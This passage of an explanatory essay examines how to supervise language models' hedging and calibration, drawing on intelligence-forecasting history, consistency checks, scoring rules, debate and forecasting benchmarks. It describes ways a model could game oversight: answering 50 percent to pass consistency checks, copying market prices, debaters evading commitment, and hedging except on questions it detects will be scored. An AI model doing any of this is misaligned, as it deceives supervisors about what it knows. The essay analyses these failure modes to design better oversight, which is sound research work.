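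"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) reviewed the evaluations behind popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for indicating uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers use such tests both to train models and to compare finished ones, so a model that answers "I don't know" can look worse than one that guesses confidently.

This kind of grading encourages the opposite of the fault Kent complained about. An analyst who wrote "serious possibility" could avoid being marked wrong, but a model that names no answer always gets zero. If the grader looks only at the answer, "probably 1912" scores the same as "1912". Such grading doesn't penalize the word "probably", but it also doesn't reward a model for saving the word for answers that are likely to be wrong.

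The argument applies to questions that have a short, checkable answer. When someone asks whether to change careers or how a war will end, the grader has no solution to check against, and the score depends on the preferences of people or other models. Noncommittal answers are more likely to score well on such questions.

### What developers ask for in writing

Developers' rules are closer to what a good grader would reward. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a May 2024 document on how its models should behave, ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested ranked confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones.

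Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls for calibrated confidence and says Claude should generally avoid being deliberately vague. Claude can still express honest uncertainty, or decline to answer if it does so openly.

Such rules affect a model only as far as its training and grading reflect them. Like Directive 203, they do not ensure that anyone scores the results.

### Why a model hedges

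Ulmer and colleagues note that people hedge partly to avoid the social cost of being wrong, and that users may assume language models have similar motives, though none of the evidence here shows that they do. A model can hedge because people hedged in the text it learned from, because graders rewarded hedging, or because its answers to the question vary. Ulmer and colleagues found that five commercial models' use of uncertain language depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. The match between that language and the accuracy of the models' answers ranged from perfect to worse than none.

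Fein and colleagues did not examine how far models pick up their reward models' biases. Researchers could test this for hedging by training copies of one model with graders that treat hedges differently, then comparing each copy's wording with its confidence across repeated answers. If one copy hedged more than another but was equally confident, the grader would be the likely cause. Most tests of models' hedging used short factual questions, on which the usual problem was too little hedging. They provide much less evidence about forecasts and contested advice, where human experts have most often been vague.

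## Applying tournament rules to the supervision of AI

Nobody can grade a forecast about 2028 today, and many questions that people ask chatbots have no answer that a grader could look up. A supervisor can still ask a model several related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, imagine a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. To be consistent, it must give the team at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40 percent, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although the check can't show which.

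Such checks can find errors even in systems that outperform people. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human, but its estimate of a player's winning chances sometimes changed by up to 69 percent when the researchers rotated or mirrored a position whose orientation made no difference. They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make bail decisions, and it sometimes granted bail only after they had added a crime to the defendant's record. Many bail decisions cannot be verified, because nobody learns whether a suspect held in jail would have reoffended.

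### Answers that never contradict each other

Vague answers pass these checks easily. "It is possible that the ceasefire will hold" and "It is possible that the ceasefire will collapse" can both be true. Kent reserved "possible" for cases where the analyst had no basis for odds, so there are no odds to compare.

A model required to give numbers can still give uninformative ones. A negation check tests whether the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 100 percent, so a model can pass by giving 50 percent to both. The check would fail a model that gives a ceasefire an 80 percent chance of holding and, when asked separately, a 30 percent chance of collapsing, although those answers may be much more useful.

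Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models with ten kinds of check and noted that answering 50 percent to everything would pass at least three. By their formulas, it would pass seven. It would fail a check on two events in sequence. For example, the chance of an election this year, multiplied by the chance that the government loses if there is one, must equal the chance that both happen. A model that always answers 50 percent gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the product, but 0.5 for the chance that both happen.

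Giving every outcome 50 percent also fails when exactly one of three outcomes must happen. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four models for the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss in each of the tournament's 104 matches. If a model gave 50 percent to each, its probabilities would add up to 150 percent.

But a model that sees all three outcomes together can pass a consistency check by giving each a probability of one third. Supervisors can make this harder by asking about each outcome in a separate conversation. Even then, a model that had learned to give the long-run average for every type of event could be perfectly consistent without providing any information about the case at hand. Paleka and colleagues expect that a model would struggle to pass many different checks without a coherent picture of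 the world. That seems likely, but a model with a coherent picture could still give uninformative forecasts.

### Does consistency make forecasts more accurate?

More consistent models tend to be more accurate. For the two checks based on conditional probabilities, Paleka and colleagues found correlations of 0.69 to 0.92 between inconsistency and the Brier score. For the negation check, which a model can pass by always answering 50 percent, the correlation ranged from −0.36 to 0.67, depending on the questions and the measure. Part of the relationship exists because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, and the researchers tested only a limited selection of models.

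Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions between related questions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used to adjust them, but not reliably better on other checks or on accuracy. The researchers warned that a model trained on consistency could learn to satisfy the measure without forecasting any better.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) made AI forecasts both more accurate and more consistent. They had GPT-5.1 search the news and forecast clusters of related questions, then trained a smaller model to read its forecasts and reasoning and revise the forecasts. The training penalised three things about equally: the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, contradictions between related answers, and departures from the original forecasts. On new questions, the Brier score improved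 by 9.3 percent, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82 to 90 percent.

GPT-5.1's original forecasts were inconsistent. When exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, their probabilities should have added up to 1, but the squared difference between the total and 1 averaged 0.224. Giving each of three outcomes a 50 percent chance would produce a squared difference of 0.25.

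Without the consistency penalty, accuracy still improved by 9.7 percent, about as much as with it, so the penalty did not cause the gain. But the forecasts contradicted one another much more often. When the researchers hid GPT-5.1's reasoning from the smaller model, most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. When they simply asked GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent, it did so perfectly, but its Brier score got 4 percent worse.

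### A measure that penalised 50-50 answers

An earlier method, contrast-consistent search, dealt directly with the 50 percent answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to find out what a model represents as true, even when its written answers are false. The method ignores those answers and uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

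The researchers took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that a statement is true. Call the probe's probability for the claim p and its probability for the denial q. Without using any correct answers, they looked for the probe with the lowest average loss, where

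loss = (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalizes a probe when its probabilities for a claim and its negation don't add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would incur no penalty from this term, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, the square of the smaller of the two probabilities. The table below compares the loss with the Brier score for p when the claim is true.

| p and q | Negation term | Confidence term | Loss | Brier score if the claim is true |
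|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The loss is the same for 0.9 and 0.1 as for 0.1 and 0.9, so it rewards confident answers whether they are true or false. It also penalises justified uncertainty. For an event with a 60 percent chance, the Brier score rewards saying 60 percent, but this loss would be lower for 90 percent and lowest for certainty. Penalising uncertainty matters less for questions with definite answers, like the one about cats, than it would for forecasts.

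Because the loss does not determine which side is true, Burns and colleagues tried both ways of labelling the probe's answers and reported the more accurate one. Averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. In one test, Burns and colleagues put false answers in the prompt to mislead the models, which lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent but did not lower the probe's. The method therefore seemed to be finding something close to knowledge.

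*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) later undermined that interpretation. It proved that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe that output "true" whenever a question had an even number of letters, and "false" otherwise, would be perfectly consistent and confident.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers ran experiments to test whether the search would find them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many probes had learned to detect the added word instead. In another test, the prompts included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict that opinion.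 *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise questions the method's assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

Consistency can still be useful when the model has already learned what the supervisor wants. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had models label answers as true or false, and searched for a set in which the model could predict each label from the others. Giving every answer the same label would make the labels easy to predict, much as giving 50 percent to both a claim and its negation passes a consistency check. The researchers prevented this with simple logical rules, such as the rule that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. On maths solutions and common misconceptions, training on these labels worked about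 as well as training on correct ones.

The method failed when Wen and colleagues secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this preference, and its choices were no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) notes that such training is not really unsupervised, because the pretrained model has already learned from an enormous amount of data. Wen and colleagues also asked only for true-or-false labels, so their results don't show whether the method would produce honest probabilities.

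### What the human remedies would fix

Suppose a user asks a model whether a ceasefire will last until March and gets the answer that it "could hold, though serious risks remain". Supervisors could try each remedy that people have tried on analysts.

An official vocabulary would force the model to choose a term with a defined range, which would make contradictions visible even in verbal forecasts. Under Directive 203, "likely" means at least 55 percent, so a model that called both the survival and the collapse of the ceasefire likely would be giving them a combined probability of at least 110 percent. Software could reject any answer without an approved term, which no editor at the CIA managed to do consistently. But a model could still answer every question with "roughly even chance", which is also an approved term.

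Numerical probabilities would remove the guesswork about what a word means and let supervisors calculate Brier scores. But a model could still answer 50 percent when it has the information to give a more definite estimate.

Resolution criteria would specify what counts as the end of the ceasefire, whether one shell or a declared resumption of war. Consistency checks need them too, because two questions can look like opposites while leaving a third possibility open. When Yuan and colleagues used a language model to screen the related questions they had generated, it rejected one of 1,581 negations and 35 of 404 attempts to divide the possible outcomes into three or more. But a narrow question may miss what the user cares about, a problem the tournament's question writers also faced.

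Scoring many answers is the only one of these remedies that directly penalises habitual hedging. A model that answers 50 percent to a question about one ceasefire may have no better information. If it gives the same answer for 500 ceasefires, and other forecasters with the same news do much better, it is either ignorant or withholding information.

Independent readers, whether people or models, could infer probabilities from long answers that state none, as analysts did for intelligence reports. Supervisors could then score those numbers against the outcomes. If the readers disagreed widely, supervisors could penalise the answer for being unclear before the outcomes were known. Readers' own opinions may influence their numbers, so supervisors should also ask some readers for a forecast without showing them the answer. Penalising disagreement alone would not discourage hedging, because readers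 agree almost perfectly on what "about even" means.

### Forecasting benchmarks

Researchers already run tournaments for models, the best known of which is ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group, models in ForecastBench give probabilities for events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so they cannot have memorised the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates others from databases on subjects such as share prices or armed conflict.

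In April 2026, superforecasters still led the main ranking. On market questions they scored 80.3 points to the best model's 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no model had done before. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

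The institute, which runs the benchmark, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of newer models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the newer models are being compared with old forecasts instead of competing against people who are forecasting now. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect a new round of human forecasts in the autumn.

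A more important problem for supervisors is that the models can see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared models' scores on market questions with those of the prices they had been given. As of 11 August, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test had scored worse than the price. None had beaten it by more than luck could explain, given the number of forecasters tested. A model could therefore have ranked very high by copying the price. Its answers would be accurate, but supervisors could not learn from them what the model had worked out for itself, and it would have nothing to copy on questions without a market.

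### Rewards based on outcomes

Developers can also use outcomes to train a model. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes were already known. They gave it only information from before a cutoff date. The model produced eight forecasts for each question, and the training favoured those that scored above the average for that question.

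With the Brier score as the reward, the model's Brier score on 965 new questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165. Always forecasting 28.5 percent, the share of the events that happened, would have scored about 0.204. The model's calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.110 to 0.057. The model improved only slightly at ranking events that happened above those that did not, so it seems to have learned mainly to state better calibrated probabilities.

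The researchers also tried four other strictly proper scoring rules. In theory all five reward honesty, but the models trained on them differed. The rule that puts the most weight on errors near 50 percent produced the smallest improvement, with a Brier score of 0.173 and a calibration error of 0.095. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

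Similar rewards work for factual questions, where right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward was

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90 percent earns −0.81. One might worry that the model would give answers it knew were wrong and report zero confidence. That would earn exactly 0. An honest model whose answer has probability p of being right expects p², so it always does best to give its most likely answer.

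Not every proper scoring rule has this advantage. With the logarithmic score instead, which penalises confident errors without limit, a model with a 50 percent chance of being right would average about −0.19. It could score 0 by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the model trained with the Brier term had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for one trained only on whether its answers were right. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1 and 63.0 percent. On six other sets of questions, which neither model had trained on, the calibration errors were 0.21 and 0.46. A smaller benefit carried over to new subjects, though all of those questions had answers that a grader could check.

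### Cross-examining a model

In a debate, two models argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that the judge can reward the honest one without being able to answer the question alone. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people played the debaters and argued about physics puzzles. The dishonest debater could often avoid committing to a definite claim. One debater, when asked what would happen to the water level if an iceberg's density varied, pretended not to understand and asked a question in return. Others used an ambiguous term and chose its meaning after they saw the objection.

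To solve this, the researchers let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to what the opponent has said since, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit. A dishonest debater must either settle the details in advance, which exposes the flaw, or risk giving contradictory answers. The researchers couldn't copy human debaters, so they designed ways to approximate this, including teams of two. They thought the questioning helped, but they had not solved the problem of arguments so long that neither side could find the error.

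*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version for models in which one debater erases the other's memory of the debate and asks it to commit to whether a statement is true or false. That would stop a model from changing what "a real possibility" meant, but it could also force an honest model that thinks the chance is 60 percent to answer as if it were certain. *AI safety via debate* (2018) suggests that debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated its confidence in it. This would let debaters admit doubt safely, but without some penalty for understating confidence, a debater could avoid attack by calling everything uncertain.

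The evidence for debate is mixed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites one study in which debate helped judges when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did, and another in which training models to debate improved judges' accuracy by about 4 percent.

### Scoring a secret sample

Supervisors may be able to learn the outcomes of only some questions. A simple example shows how many they need. Suppose one model always answers 50 percent, while a second, well-informed model gives 80 percent to the outcome it rates more likely and is right 80 percent of the time. The second model's answers are sometimes inconsistent. For instance, it may give 80 percent to a claim and 30 percent to the claim's denial, which makes the squared gap (0.8 + 0.3 − 1)² = 0.01. Suppose the second model receives that penalty on every answer and the first receives none.

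If supervisors check only for consistency, the hedger wins. Now suppose they also score a random share s of the answers on outcomes, and neither model can tell which answers they will choose. The hedger's average penalty is 0.25s, and the informed model's is 0.16s + 0.01. The informed model wins when

0.09s > 0.01

which means that supervisors must score more than about 11 percent of the answers.

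The required share depends heavily on how much information the informed model has. If that model is calibrated and has confidence p, its advantage over the hedger on each scored answer is (p − 0.5)².

| Confidence | Advantage per scored answer | Share that supervisors must score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 | Even 100% gives only a tie |
| 70% | 0.04 | More than 25% |
| 80% | 0.09 | More than 11% |
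| 90% | 0.16 | More than 6% |

A small consistency penalty can thus cancel the reward for modest but real knowledge. Supervisors could reduce the penalty or give the outcome scores more weight. If they counted each outcome score six times, scoring 2 percent of the answers would be just enough for the model at 80 percent.

They would also need enough scored answers to rule out luck. The informed model's Brier score on a single answer is either 0.04 or 0.64, so its average varies by chance. If the events are independent, its advantage of 0.09 reaches twice the typical error in that average after about 30 scored answers.

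The model must not know which questions supervisors will score. If it can recognise them, perhaps because they have dates and resolution criteria, it can learn to give informative answers to those and hedge on the rest. Supervisors should therefore wait until the model has answered before choosing which questions to score, and those questions should look like all the others.

### Where the comparison fails

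A secret sample can include only questions whose outcomes eventually become known. Nobody will learn what would have happened if a user had stayed in her old job, and people may never agree on whether a policy was fair. Many of the intelligence judgments that Abbot Smith tried to score in the 1960s could not be checked either. But intelligence estimates were mostly about facts and events, whereas people often ask chatbots for advice that has no outcome to record. Rewarding good forecasts may also make a model less evasive when it gives advice. The results of Damani and colleagues give some reason to hope so, but their questions were far more like trivia than like advice.

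Training also exploits flaws in scoring far more thoroughly than people do. The 15 Canadian analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study made 2,315 unconditional forecasts in about six years. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, each model made about 50,000 forecasts in 200 training steps, and the software adjusted the model after every step. Few forecasters in the Good Judgment Project probably noticed that its daily averaging could reward misstated beliefs. Training does not depend on anyone noticing such a flaw, because it will make misstated forecasts more common if they happen to score better.

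Unlike an analyst, a model has no career to protect. An analyst may keep hedging after her agency changes its rules, because she remembers what happened to a colleague who was wrong. A developer who finds that a grader rewards hedging can change the grader and train the model again. But the developer has a reputation to protect, and may prefer a model that avoids definite answers on subjects that could embarrass the company. Human forecasters may also feel proud or ashamed of their records when they see a leaderboard, but supervisors can't rely on a model to react that way. A model's record affects its answers only if somebody uses the record in training or shows it to the model.

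Models are also much easier to question repeatedly than people. Kent could ask his colleagues what they had meant by "serious possibility", but if he had asked again the next day, they would have remembered the question. A supervisor can ask a model the same question a hundred times in separate conversations, reword it, reverse it, and search for the versions most likely to expose a contradiction. When Fluri and colleagues searched for inconsistencies in the chess program, they found up to nine times as many as with random positions. Questioning a model this way costs less than interviewing analysts, but Yuan and colleagues still needed about seven questions for every forecast they wanted to improve, and cost and running time kept them from checking large numbers of related forecasts together.
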